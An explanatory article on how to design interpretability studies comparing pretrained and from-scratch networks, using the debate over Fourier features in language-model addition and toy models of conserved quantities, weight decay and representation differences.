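# Comparing a pretrained and a from-scratch network on the same task: how to design the interpretability study

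## What is compared, and what would it mean for initialisation to shape features?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps so that the network's outputs move closer to the right answers on a set of examples. The initialisation is the set of weights the network has when training on the task of interest begins. Researchers often draw these weights at random and train the network from scratch. They can also start from the final weights of earlier training on different data or a different objective. That earlier training is called pretraining, and the further training on the task of interest is called fine-tuning.

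Interpretability is the study of what trained networks compute internally. In a paired comparison, a researcher trains networks of one architecture on one task, some from pretrained weights (the pretrained arm) and some from random weights (the from-scratch arm), and then looks for internal differences between them. The hard part is defining what counts as an internal difference and working out which differences can be attributed to the starting weights.

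### The vocabulary, on small networks

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) describes a small network that illustrates most of the terms. Its input is a list of 32 values, each 0 or 1. One output is trained to match the value of one input, A, and the other to indicate whether the sum of four other inputs, W, X, Y and Z, is odd. The remaining inputs are noise.

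A network has layers of simple units between its input and output. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and passes on the result. In a common design called ReLU, the unit passes on zero if the sum is negative. The units' values for a particular input are called activations, and they change with the input, while the weights are fixed once training ends.

A representation is the pattern of activations a layer produces across a set of inputs. A feature is a property of the input that can be identified in those activations, such as "W + X + Y + Z is odd". A feature is often encoded as a direction, a weighted combination of units whose value rises when the property is present. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020), an essay that set out much of this vocabulary, gives the example of units in image networks that respond to curved edges at one orientation.

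Definitions differ on whether the network must also use the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, requires a feature to be causally relevant as well as predictive. Lampinen and colleagues don't require causal relevance. Their looser definition is better for comparing arms because it separates whether a feature is present from whether it has any effect.

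A probe addresses the first of these. It is a small classifier trained to read a property off the activations, for instance to predict A from the last layer before the output. Lampinen and colleagues' probe could read A with at least 98% accuracy from an untrained, randomly initialised network. So a successful probe shows that the information reaches that layer, but not that training put it there. It also doesn't show whether or how the network uses the information, as Sawant and Krejčí (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*.

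A mechanism is the series of steps by which a network's components turn features into an output. For example, a network could determine whether exactly one of X and Y is 1 by computing "at least one, and not both" or "X without Y, or Y without X". These mechanisms give the same output on every input but use different intermediate features.

Researchers use ablation to find out which steps a network relies on. They remove or overwrite part of the computation and see what changes. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) applies ablation to a network that combines two reorderings of five objects into one. The paper proposed that the network turns each reordering into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and reads the answer off the product. The network's loss, a measure of error, was about 0.000002. Removing the main directions that carry the product raised it to 7.55,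 worse than random guessing at about 4.8. Removing the directions that carry each input on its own changed nothing. Yet in most of the units these input directions accounted for about 77% of the variance in activation and the product for about 11%, so the share of a representation that a feature takes up is a poor guide to how much the network relies on it.

### The counterfactual

The claim that initialisation shapes features is a claim about what would have happened with different starting weights. For a network fine-tuned from pretrained weights, the question is how its final features would differ if only the starting weights had changed, while the architecture, the task data and their order, the training rule and the number of steps stayed the same.

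Let N(w, s) be the network trained from starting weights w, where the seed s fixes the remaining random choices, such as data order. Let M be a measurement of the network's features, such as the accuracy of a probe. The effect of the starting weights is then M(N(w_pretrained, s)) − M(N(w_random, s)). No single random draw is the true alternative to the pretrained weights, so the second term is a distribution over draws, and one pair of networks gives one sample of the difference.

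Changing only the starting weights also leaves open whether to compare the networks after the same number of training steps or at the same accuracy. Both comparisons are defensible, but they are different experiments. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a similar problem in tracing a model's behaviour back to its training examples. In one method, researchers imagine reshuffling the data and training again; in another, they hold the actual run fixed. The two methods answer different questions, and researchers often confuse them. In the pretraining study, the choice matters when one arm learns faster. If the from-scratch arm needs ten times as many steps to master the task, a comparison at equal steps sets a fully trained network against a partly trained one, while a comparison at equal accuracy gives the from-scratch arm ten times as much training on the task.

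### Four claims that are easy to run together

"Pretraining changes what the network learns" can mean any of the following:

1. Performance: the pretrained arm learns faster or ends up more accurate.
2. Presence: some feature appears in one arm and not in the other.
3. Encoding: both arms have the feature, but in different layers or directions, or with different strength.
4. Mechanism: the arms reach the answer by different steps.

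Performance is the easiest to test, and the results vary. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared pretrained models of electrical brain recordings with the same architectures trained from scratch. Averaged over five datasets, pretraining helped most of the models, helped one only a little, and did not help another (BIOT). *David vs. Goliath in Next Activity Prediction* (2026) compared networks that predict the next activity in a recorded process. Fine-tuned versions of the language model GPT-2 showed no consistent advantage over from-scratch networks of matching size. Both comparisons use only performance scores, so they don't show whether pretraining changes the features a network learns.

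Learning one feature first can have almost no effect on the final representation. Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on A alone until they had learned it, then added the odd-or-even output. At the end of training, the two features took up very nearly the same shares of the representation as in networks trained on both from the start, because those networks learn A first anyway.

The clearest case of initialisation affecting whether a feature is present comes from theory. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that, with limited data, a network can learn a feature from a pretrained start that it fails to learn from a random one. The pretrained representation need not already contain that feature, so finding it only in the fine-tuned network doesn't prove that it was inherited from pretraining.

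Two networks can also differ in which features are present while encoding everything else in the same way. According to *An empirical study of task and feature correlations* (2025), a network trained on one task still encodes some input features irrelevant to that task. Suppose that fine-tuning leaves one of these features intact. The pretrained network then has one more feature than the from-scratch network, though both may encode everything the task requires in the same layer and with the same strength, and compute the answer in the same way. In this hypothetical case, a researcher who only counted features would be right to report that pretraining affected which features are present, but wrong to conclude that it changed how the network encodes the other features or computes the answer.

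It is easy to change how a network encodes a feature without changing its mechanism. In a ReLU network, suppose one unit's incoming weights and bias are divided by ten and its outgoing weights are multiplied by ten. The unit's activation falls to a tenth and its variance to a hundredth, but the next layer's input stays the same. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) builds on this symmetry.

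Training can also change how a network encodes features. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a network of the A-and-parity kind, A explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the harder feature around 5%, though the network computed both perfectly. Pretraining on the harder feature narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The final step is a linear readout by design, whichever feature is trained first, but these variance figures can't show whether the earlier steps also stay the same.

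Finally, two networks can perform equally well using different mechanisms. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) examined small networks that do modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock (8 + 6 = 2 on a twelve-hour dial). Networks with similar structures used qualitatively different procedures. Their width and the strength of their attention (the part that moves information between input positions) influenced which procedure they used. The study did not involve pretraining, so it shows only that you can't identify a network's mechanism from its correct answers alone.

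Even that is disputed. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both procedures are versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, and differ only at a low level. Anyone testing the mechanism claim has to decide beforehand how detailed the descriptions being compared should be. Otherwise, almost any two networks could be judged the same or different.

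### What else comes with pretrained weights

Pretrained weights contain learned features, but they differ from random weights in other respects too, and the formula above lumps all of these together.

One way initialisation can shape features is through the scale of the weights. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) reviews older experiments that varied only how the random weights were drawn, so no network started with learned features. In one experiment, a network converged under one method and failed to converge under another. In another, the gap in test error reached 12%. The relative scale of weights within a network also matters. In *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, units that began with identical features and identical contributions took on different roles because their incoming and outgoing weights differed in relative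 size. A from-scratch arm could therefore differ from a pretrained one because of scale alone. An additional arm with scale-matched initialisation (random weights with the mean and variance of the pretrained ones) is meant to detect this.

The pretrained weights also include the embedding table, where a language model first looks up a vector for each word or word fragment. These vectors may already arrange related items, such as numerals, in a useful order before any later layer processes them. If the table alone explains the difference between the arms, the claim that pretraining shaped the network's features must be narrowed to the claim that pretraining supplied a good encoding of the inputs.

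The two arms also differ in total data and compute, because the pretrained arm has had more training. In the theory developed in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, the number of examples needed to learn from scratch grows with the number of features. A feature missing from the from-scratch arm might therefore have appeared with a larger dataset.

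An engineer deciding whether to pretrain doesn't need to separate the effects of scale, embeddings and extra compute, because pretraining brings all three. But each is a confound for the claim that features learned in pretraining carry over, because it could produce the same result even if they didn't.

### Why the answer matters: universality

Researchers worked out many of the best-understood mechanisms in small networks trained from scratch, because a full explanation is feasible at that scale. The language models people use are pretrained, so if a network's starting weights shape the solution it learns, an explanation of the small network may not hold for the large one. Whether it does is the central question in a dispute over how pretrained language models add numbers.

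The optimistic view is the universality hypothesis, which Olah and colleagues state as "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. They had found curve detectors in four families of image networks, and a couple of low-level features also appeared in networks trained on photographs of places instead of the usual photographs of objects, but they called this evidence anecdotal. If the strongest form of the hypothesis holds, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features. If it is mostly false, they would have to pick a few important models and study those. Sawant and Krejčí think that without universality, the effort to understand language models would be practically doomed. That seems too strong, because a mechanism in one widely used model is worth knowing even if no other model shares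 it. Olah and colleagues did not think the failure of universality would be fatal either.

Chughtai and colleagues divided the universality hypothesis into a strong form, in which the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways, and a weak form, in which models share underlying principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary features. Their results supported the weak form. All their networks used the matrix mechanism, but across 50 seeds they differed in which sets of matrices they learned, and in how many. Two of the sets came up most often and one never appeared, so the choice wasn't pure chance.

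The case for more than weak universality draws on comparisons of whole representations. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) collects findings of similar representations across random initialisations, widths, architectures and training datasets, and even between vision and language models, with the similarity growing as models improve. A natural interpretation is that representations mirror the structure of the data. If so, a pretrained and a from-scratch network that train long enough on the same task should learn similar representations despite their different initialisations.

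The opposite view is that each network reaches its own solution, which depends partly on the path its training took. Some of the support for this view comes from doubts about how similarity is measured. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that making networks deeper or wider can alone inflate similarity scores. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent global convergence disappeared, though networks still agreed on which inputs are close neighbours. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) warns that circuits found in a specialised language model may not reappear when the model is retrained from another seed. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) takes an intermediate position, that networks trained from two different seeds learn the same features, but only up to a rotation of the space in which the features lie. Barez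 and colleagues judge that the evidence supports weak universality but is thinner for the strong form, which fits the results above.

Little of this evidence tests the effect of pretraining directly, because most of it comes from varying the seed, the size or the architecture. Different seeds draw starting weights from the same random distribution, and pretrained weights are nothing like a typical draw from it. From-scratch networks could therefore learn the same features in every run and still all differ from a fine-tuned network. From-scratch networks can also learn different features from one another, as Chughtai and colleagues found. In that case, a difference between one pretrained network and one from-scratch network may have nothing to do with pretraining.

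## What did one comparison on addition find, and what did later experiments change?

The dispute over how language models add numbers started with *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained GPT-2-XL, a language model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion weights, to do addition in two ways. They fine-tuned one network from the pretrained weights and trained another from random weights. The fine-tuned network got 99.74% of held-out sums right, and the from-scratch network got 94.44%. The fine-tuned network also represented numbers by periodic patterns that the from-scratch network lacked, and the researchers concluded that pretraining is crucial for this way of adding.

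Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2-XL has one token for each whole number up to 520, so Zhou and colleagues used only operands from 0 to 260 to keep every operand and answer to one token. They worded each sum in one of five ways, such as "Put together 15 and 93", and held back 20% of the examples for validation and testing, which left 27,400 for training.

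### How a few waves add 15 and 93

The network's last step gives each token a score, and the token with the highest score is its answer. Before that, each layer adds two outputs to a running total, one from attention and one from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block that processes each position in the text separately. Because the outputs are added together, Zhou and colleagues could convert each one into scores on its own and see which answers' scores it raised.

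For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all the even numbers. The attention output in layer 40 raised the scores of numbers at intervals of 5 and 10 from the correct answer, 108. Most of the MLP layers also gave higher scores to numbers near 108 than to distant ones.

A Fourier transform can measure such patterns by rewriting the scores for the numbers 0 to 520 as a sum of waves, where wave k repeats every 520/k numbers. Most of the waves with short periods were weak, but a few were strong, with periods around 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. In this literature, Fourier features are representations of numbers built from a few strong waves like these.

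No single wave identifies the answer, 108. A wave of period 2 can peak at every even number, and a wave of period 10 at 98, 108, 118 and so on. A wave of period 520 has one broad peak that can sit near 108, but its height falls by less than 0.01% one step from the peak, so it barely separates 108 from 107. When the waves are added, the short ones raise the total at numbers ending in 8, and the long ones raise it at numbers near 108. In this example, the five strongest waves were enough to produce 108.

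Zhou and colleagues also ran the whole test set with only one wave kept at a time. With only the period-2 wave, the network's answer was correctly odd or even 99.59% of the time. With only the period-520 wave, its answers were wrong more than 96% of the time but clustered around the correct answer.

They then filtered out groups of waves to find out which ones the network relies on. The filter replaces an output x with the closest vector y that contributes nothing to the chosen waves. Here y minimises ‖x − y‖² subject to BFWy = 0, where W converts the output into scores for the numbers, F converts the scores into waves, and B selects the waves to remove. They set the boundary between low and high frequencies at wave 50, which has a period of 10.4. Accuracy without any filter was 99.74%.

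| Outputs filtered | Accuracy without low frequencies (long periods) | Accuracy without high frequencies (short periods) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 99.12% | 78.36% |
| MLP only | 35.89% | 98.10% |
| Both | 5.94% | 27.08% |

The errors changed in the way the wave account predicts. Without low frequencies in the MLP outputs, the answers were off by multiples of 10, so the last digit was still right. Without high frequencies in the attention outputs, they were off by less than 6. This is good evidence that the fine-tuned network uses the waves, so they meet the stricter definition of a feature, which requires a causal role. But the MLP and attention are less specialised than "MLP for size, attention for remainders" implies. Removing high frequencies from attention lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points and removing them from the MLP lowered it by less than 2, but removing them from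 both lowered it by 73, so the two parts must be partly redundant.

### The same network without pretraining

In the from-scratch network, Zhou and colleagues found no strong short-period waves in the embedding table or the layer outputs. The MLP in layer 40 alone determined the answer, and no answer was off by more than 2. They concluded that this network approximates the sum and doesn't compute remainders.

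The from-scratch network gave the exact answer 94.44% of the time, whereas the period-520 wave on its own almost never did. The network therefore can't only be approximating, and must have some fairly precise way of telling neighbouring numbers apart. The missing waves show that its representation differs from the fine-tuned network's, but not what mechanism it uses instead.

In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues looked for the part of the pretrained weights that matters. GPT-2-small, with 12 layers and 124 million weights, reached only 53.95% accuracy when it learned addition from scratch. They then gave it the pretrained embedding table, kept that table fixed during training, and started every other layer from random weights. Accuracy rose to 100%, and the result held across five seeds. Fourier features appeared in the outputs of most layers only with the pretrained table.

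The transplant is arguably the more informative of the two experiments, because both groups of GPT-2-small networks had the same number of training passes and the same learning rate (the size of the training steps). It also shows that the pretrained embedding table was enough to supply whatever pretraining contributed to accuracy on this task, without the pretrained attention and MLP weights.

### What the 2024 design leaves open

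The two GPT-2-XL networks differed in accuracy as well as in features, with the from-scratch network making about 21 times as many errors. It may have lacked Fourier features because it started from random weights, or because it had not finished learning the task. The training settings also differed. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained network for 50 passes through the data and trained the other for 500, with a starting learning rate ten times higher. It is reasonable to train a network longer when it starts from random weights, but the comparison then changes more than the starting weights.

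The number of GPT-2-XL runs is unclear because the paper gives one accuracy for each arm, with no spread across seeds. The five seeds were used in the GPT-2-small experiment.

That experiment has its own gap, because it changed both the values in the embedding table and whether training could alter them. A frozen random table would have shown the effect of freezing alone. A frozen shuffled table, with the pretrained vectors assigned to the wrong numbers, would have kept the scale of the vectors but destroyed their relation to the numbers. If the shuffled table had also led to 100% accuracy, the periodic structure could not be the explanation. That outcome seems unlikely, but neither control appears in the paper.

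### A spike in the spectrum is weak evidence

Later work found periodic number representations in many pretrained models. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, a curve that combines steady growth with rotation, and that the helix plays a strong causal role in addition. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues report equivalent wave-like structures across model families. But studies of pretrained models alone can't show whether pretraining is needed to produce these representations.

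In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) investigated where the patterns come from. The team of five includes all four people who wrote the 2024 paper. They applied the Fourier transform to embedding tables and looked for spikes, periods at which the wave is visibly stronger than at neighbouring ones. They found spikes at 2, 5 and 10 in every text-pretrained model they checked, including word-embedding methods much simpler than a modern language model. The same spikes appeared in a plain count of how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in a body of text, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others.

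So a spike may reflect little more than word frequency. Fu and colleagues therefore added a stricter test, a linear probe that reads n mod T from the embedding of the number n. Here n mod T is the remainder after dividing n by T, so 47 mod 10 is 7.

Raw accuracy is misleading here, because guessing succeeds half the time for odd versus even and only a tenth of the time for the last digit. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With T equally common classes,

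κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T).

The score is 0 for chance accuracy and 1 for perfect classification. A probe that is right 55% of the time scores 0.5 on last digits, where chance is 10%, but 0.1 on odd versus even, where chance is 50%.

The two tests can disagree. Fu and colleagues trained several networks on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. Probes on a Transformer (the design behind GPT-2 and most current language models) with about 300 million weights reached a kappa of 0.96 for odd versus even and 0.85 for the last digit. An LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time, had a stronger period-10 wave than the Transformer, but probes on it did no better than chance.

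A simplified version of their mathematical example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network stores each number as a single value, A × (last digit) + B × (number of complete tens). With A = 1 and B = 0.001, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 become 7, 7.001 and 7.002. All the numbers ending in 7 are close together, so a probe can easily identify them. With B = 100, they become 7, 107 and 207, and numbers ending in all the other digits lie between them. A linear probe then performs little better than chance. The strength of the waves that repeat every ten numbers is the same in both cases, because it depends on the average position of each last-digit group, and changing B moves all ten averages by the same amount. Fu and colleagues prove that a spike can be as large as you like while probe accuracy stays as close to chance as you like.

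Their theorem also covers the opposite case, in which the waves that repeat every T numbers have exactly zero strength, and concludes that no linear probe can beat chance. That is too strong as a general claim. Suppose three even numbers have the values 0, 0 and 3, and three odd numbers have the values 1, 1 and 1. Both groups average 1, so the period-2 wave has zero strength, yet a cut at 0.5 sorts five of the six correctly. A spectrum without visible spikes also usually has some strength at those periods. A flat spectrum therefore makes a remainder feature less likely but doesn't rule it out.

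This matters more for the from-scratch side of the 2024 comparison. The pretrained side is well supported. Fu and colleagues probed the embedding tables of GPT-2-small and GPT-2-XL and found kappas above 0.98 for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, and the filtering results don't depend on interpreting spikes. However, Zhou and colleagues used flat spectra and the pattern of errors to infer that the from-scratch GPT-2-XL lacked the features, and they did not report a remainder probe for it.

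### Long numbers and short numbers

Fu and colleagues also trained Transformers of about 300 million weights from random weights on addition alone. They used two optimisers (the rules that turn errors into weight changes), AdamW and Muon, with two seeds each. The operands had up to nine digits in one version of the task, while in the other both operands and their sum were at most 999.

The tokeniser gives each number from 0 to 999 its own token and splits longer numbers into groups of three digits. In the nine-digit task, networks trained with either optimiser had sharp spikes and near-perfect kappas for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. These networks had seen no ordinary text, so the features can't have come from pretraining.

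The proposed explanation is that splitting a number into tokens turns addition into a set of remainder problems. Take 415,827 + 236,391. The last tokens of the operands are 827 and 391, which add to 1,218. The network has to write 218 in the last position and carry 1 to the next, where 415 + 236 + 1 gives 652. In general, each output token is

c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000,

where the carry is 0 or 1. A remainder after division by 1000 also fixes the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, since all three divide 1000. In these networks the embedding table does double duty, representing the input numbers and scoring the possible outputs, so the pressure to get remainders right acts on it directly.

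When the numbers are short, their sum never wraps around. For example, 123 + 456 = 579 whether or not the network discards thousands, so no training example rewards it for computing a remainder. Fu and colleagues found no consistent representation here. Training with Muon produced spikes at periods unrelated to 2, 5 or 10, and the results with AdamW depended on the seed. The probes performed near chance for every remainder tested.

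The AdamW runs limit what the short-number experiment can show. With one seed, accuracy on unseen sums jumped late in training, after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens. With the other, the network never fitted all its training sums and its accuracy on unseen ones stayed at chance, so it can't show which features a successful from-scratch network would use. It is fair to say that the representation depended on the seed in these runs, but two seeds per optimiser, with at least one failure to learn, are weak evidence for a general rule.

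In a further experiment, Fu and colleagues trained on six-digit addition with two tokenisers, one that splits numbers into three-digit groups and one that gives most numbers a single token. The features appeared only with the three-digit groups. Both cases use the same kind of sums, so this comes closer to separating the effect of tokenisation from that of number length. The separation is imperfect because the second tokeniser has hundreds of thousands of number tokens, so each token gets far fewer training examples.

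Remainder problems don't seem to be enough either. When the researchers wrote six-digit addition in base 15, the network learned remainders for 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the probes stayed at chance, although base-16 digits wrap around just as decimal digits do. Fu and colleagues point out that 10 and 15 each split into two factors with no common divisor (2 × 5 and 3 × 5), while 16 doesn't, so the base-16 problem can't be divided into smaller independent ones. This explanation fits the three results, but it came after them, and a network adding in base 16 could still have used odd versus even.

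### Pretraining on text with scrambled numbers

To find what in the text produces these features, Fu and colleagues altered the numbers in the pretraining data. In the most drastic version, Unigram Replace, they replaced every number token with one drawn at random according to how often each appears in the data, so "In 1066" might become "In 37". Each number's overall frequency stays about the same, but it is no longer related to the words and other numbers around it.

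The Transformer trained on this text had nearly the same spikes as one trained on the original text, but probes could read remainders from it no better than chance. Number frequencies are therefore enough to produce the spikes, but probes can read remainders only when the model is trained on numbers in their usual context. Consistent with this, the kappa for the last digit fell from 0.85 to 0.29 when Fu and colleagues made a milder change, swapping in runs of numbers from other documents but keeping the order within each run.

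They then fine-tuned the network pretrained on the original text and the Unigram Replace network on six-digit and nine-digit addition. The network pretrained on the original text learned much faster on both. The Unigram Replace network is a better control than a randomly initialized network in one respect. Both pretrained networks had the same amount of pretraining on nearly the same text, so extra compute or a better scale of weights is unlikely to explain the gap.

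The comparison doesn't isolate the Fourier features, though. Unigram Replace also removes everything else a network could learn about numbers, such as their order, their sizes and any correct sums in the text. The comparison is also of learning speed, which is a measure of performance. Training on nine-digit addition produces the features from random weights, so the slower network may well have acquired them during fine-tuning.

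### How much of the 2024 claim survives

Networks with random starting weights learned Fourier features from nine-digit addition, so pretraining is not always necessary for these features. This result does not overturn the narrower 2024 finding that a from-scratch network learned single-token addition without them, and the 2026 short-number runs provide limited support for that finding. The conclusion that pretraining is crucial should be limited to cases where every number is one token.

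The short-number runs are not a replication of the 2024 experiment, however. The setups differ in many respects:

| | Zhou and colleagues, GPT-2-XL from scratch | Fu and colleagues, short numbers | Fu and colleagues, long numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | about 1.5 billion | about 300 million | about 300 million |
| Operands | 0 to 260 | 0 to 999, with sums up to 999 | one to nine digits |
| Tokens per number | one | one | up to three for an operand |
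| Wording | five English phrasings | a + b = c | a + b = c |
| Data | 27,400 training examples | about 500,000 distinct pairs | pairs sampled across lengths |
| Optimiser | AdamW | AdamW and Muon | AdamW and Muon |
| Length of training | 500 passes | 3 billion tokens, about 1,000 passes | 3 billion tokens |
| Runs | unclear | two seeds per optimiser | two seeds per optimiser |
| Evidence on features | spectra of embeddings and layer outputs | spectra and probes of embeddings | spectra and probes of embeddings |
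| Pretrained arm | yes | none | only in the separate comparison of learning speed |
| Features with periods 2, 5 and 10 | not found | not consistently found | found with both optimisers |

Two of these rows matter most for the question of starting weights. Fu and colleagues did not fine-tune a pretrained network on the short-number task, so their results can't show what pretraining would have changed there. They also probed the embedding table, whereas the 2024 study filtered the outputs of attention and the MLP. The nine-digit networks clearly have the features, but it would take an ablation to test whether they use them to add in the same way as the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL.

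## Why might the starting weights still matter after training has converged?

Training only has to get a network's outputs right, and many settings of the weights usually give the same outputs. Training nearly stops changing the weights once it reaches one of these settings, and the starting weights can affect which one it reaches. So even if both of Zhou and colleagues' GPT-2-XL networks had learned addition perfectly, they could still have differed internally.

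### A network with two weights

The smallest example has one input x, one hidden unit and one output. The hidden unit computes w1·x, and the output is w2·w1·x. Suppose the only training example has x = 1 and a correct output of 1, with the loss

L = ½(w2w1 − 1)².

Any two weights whose product is 1 solve the task.

Gradient flow is an idealised form of training in which the weights move continuously downhill on the loss, as if the training steps were infinitely small. Each weight changes at a rate equal to minus the slope of the loss in that weight:

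dw1/dt = −(w2w1 − 1)·w2

dw2/dt = −(w2w1 − 1)·w1

The rate of change of w1² is 2w1 times the first line, or −2(w2w1 − 1)·w1w2. The rate of change of w2² is 2w2 times the second line, which comes to the same expression. The two squares always rise or fall by the same amount, so their difference,

D = w1² − w2²,

keeps its starting value throughout training.

Together with w1w2 = 1, the constant value of D determines where training ends. A network that starts at (w1, w2) = (0.1, 0.1) has D = 0, so it ends at (1, 1). A network that starts at (2, 0.1) has D = 3.99. Substituting w2 = 1/w1 gives w1² − 1/w1² = 3.99, so the network ends near (2.06, 0.49). Both networks output x for every input x, but the hidden unit's activation is about twice as large in the second. More training won't change either network's weights, because the loss and its slope are both zero. The networks differ only in how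 they encode x, since they compute the output in the same steps.

Similar laws hold for parts of real architectures. *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) derives conserved quantities for attention layers and for the blocks of convolutional image networks. The proofs assume gradient flow, but under certain conditions gradient descent on random batches approximately conserves the same quantities, with an error that scales with the square of the step size.

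The Adam family of optimisers behaves differently. In a simplified version of Adam, every weight moves at the same speed, in a direction set only by the sign of the slope. For two weights, the conserved quantity is then |w1| − |w2|, and the start at (2, 0.1) leads to about (2.33, 0.43) instead. Marcotte and colleagues searched numerically for a conserved quantity in larger layers and found none. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL with AdamW, a member of this family, so the two-weight law can't be applied directly to their networks. Their starting weights could still have had a lasting effect, because the end point can depend on the start even without a conserved quantity.

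### How weight decay erases the difference

Weight decay is a common addition to training that pulls every weight towards zero in proportion to its size. With strength λ, it adds −λw1 to the first equation and −λw2 to the second. The terms from the loss still cancel in D, which leaves dD/dt = −2λD, so

D(t) = D(0)·exp(−2λt).

Marcotte and colleagues prove the general version, which turns each law that holds without weight decay into one that holds with it.

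With λ = 0.01, D halves about every 35 units of time, or about 3,500 steps of gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.01 (100 steps per unit of time). The network that started at (2, 0.1) first settles near (2.06, 0.49), and by 3,500 steps it has drifted to about (1.55, 0.64). After 23,000 steps, D is at 1% of its starting value and both weights are within 2% of 1. The output hardly changes during the drift.

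If two arms differ only in something left over from their starting weights that the task doesn't constrain, the difference should shrink with stronger weight decay (λ) or longer training. The amount of shrinkage should depend on the product λ × learning rate × number of steps, so doubling λ should halve the number of steps needed for the same shrinkage. To test this, a researcher can train both arms at several values of λ, measure the difference at successive checkpoints and plot it against that product. If the explanation is right, the curves should roughly coincide. If the difference remains when the product is well above 1, something else is maintaining it.

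Some runs should omit weight decay, because D can drift for reasons other than weight decay. According to *Neural Mechanics* (2020), momentum, random batches and finite step sizes also break these conservation laws.

The prediction also points to another imbalance in the 2024 addition experiment. The from-scratch arm had ten times the passes and ten times the starting learning rate, so it had about 100 times as much cumulative weight decay, if the weight-decay setting, batch size and learning-rate schedule were otherwise the same.

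Starting weights can also affect a network's answers on new inputs. For example, a model might have output a·x1 + b·x2 and a single training example, with x1 = x2 = 1 and a correct output of 1. Training changes a and b by equal amounts. A model that starts at (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5), and one that starts at (1, −1) ends at (1.5, −0.5). Both are right on the training example, but for x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 the first outputs 0.5 and the second outputs 1.5.

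Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, solves this kind of model exactly. Grokking is an improvement on unseen data that comes long after a network has fitted its training data. In Kim's theory, it happens as weight decay slowly removes the part of the weights that the training data don't constrain. This takes on the order of

(1 − β) / (learning rate × λ)

steps, where β is the momentum, the fraction of each step that carries over into the next. In an experiment on modular addition, the measured delay was almost exactly proportional to this expression.

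The proof covers only models whose output is linear in their weights, trained on all the data at once. Kim doesn't analyse optimisers such as AdamW, and the theory doesn't cover features that a network forms during training. The factor (1 − β) also depends on how the software applies weight decay. It appears when the decay passes through the momentum term and disappears when the software shrinks the weights directly, in which case the process takes ten times as long with β = 0.9.

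### One function, many representations

In the two-weight network, the solutions on each side of zero differ by a single number, but solutions in larger networks can differ in many more ways. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied two-layer linear networks, where the output is W2W1x and W1 and W2 are matrices. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W1 with QW1 and W2 with W2Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel, but it can change the hidden activations a great deal.

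Braun and colleagues worked out the full set of weights that solve a given task and sorted them by their hidden representations. At one extreme, the representation is almost arbitrary. For example, they found weights that correctly placed items in a hierarchy while the hidden activations, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant. At the other extreme, in the solutions with the smallest sum of squared weights, the training data determine how similar the hidden activations are for any two inputs, so the representations can differ only by a rotation or reflection of the hidden space.

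Weight decay favours small weights, so it pushes networks towards this second extreme, just as it pushes the two-weight network towards (1, 1). Braun and colleagues proved that robustness to noise in the weights forces the representation to reflect the task, but that low error on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not. In the two-weight network, small random changes to both weights raise the expected loss 2.2 times as much at (2.06, 0.49) as at (1, 1), so robustness to these changes favours (1, 1).

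Two networks with equal test accuracy could therefore have very different representations, and the difference might not affect what they compute. Networks can also have similar representations but compute different functions. In simulations, Braun and colleagues measured how well one network's hidden activations could predict another's. The score depended mainly on which kinds of solution they compared, and much less on whether the two networks computed the same function.

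These proofs apply only to two-layer linear networks, and they describe which solutions exist, not which ones training finds. In simulations with a ReLU network that classifies handwritten digits, Braun and colleagues adjusted the weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while the predicted class of every training image stayed the same. They had to optimise for that picture deliberately, which ordinary training does not do, so the differences between a pretrained and a from-scratch network are likely to be much smaller than the theory allows.

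### Lazy and rich training

How much training changes the features depends partly on the scale of the starting weights. In the two-weight network, the hidden unit's activation depends on w1, and w2 is the readout weight. When training starts from (w1, w2) = (0.1, 0.1), both weights grow tenfold. When it starts from (2, 0.1), w1 rises by only 3% while w2 grows almost fivefold, so training mostly increases the readout weight on a feature the network already had. When it starts from (0.1, 2), w1 grows almost fivefold and w2 rises by only 3%, so nearly all the change is in the feature.

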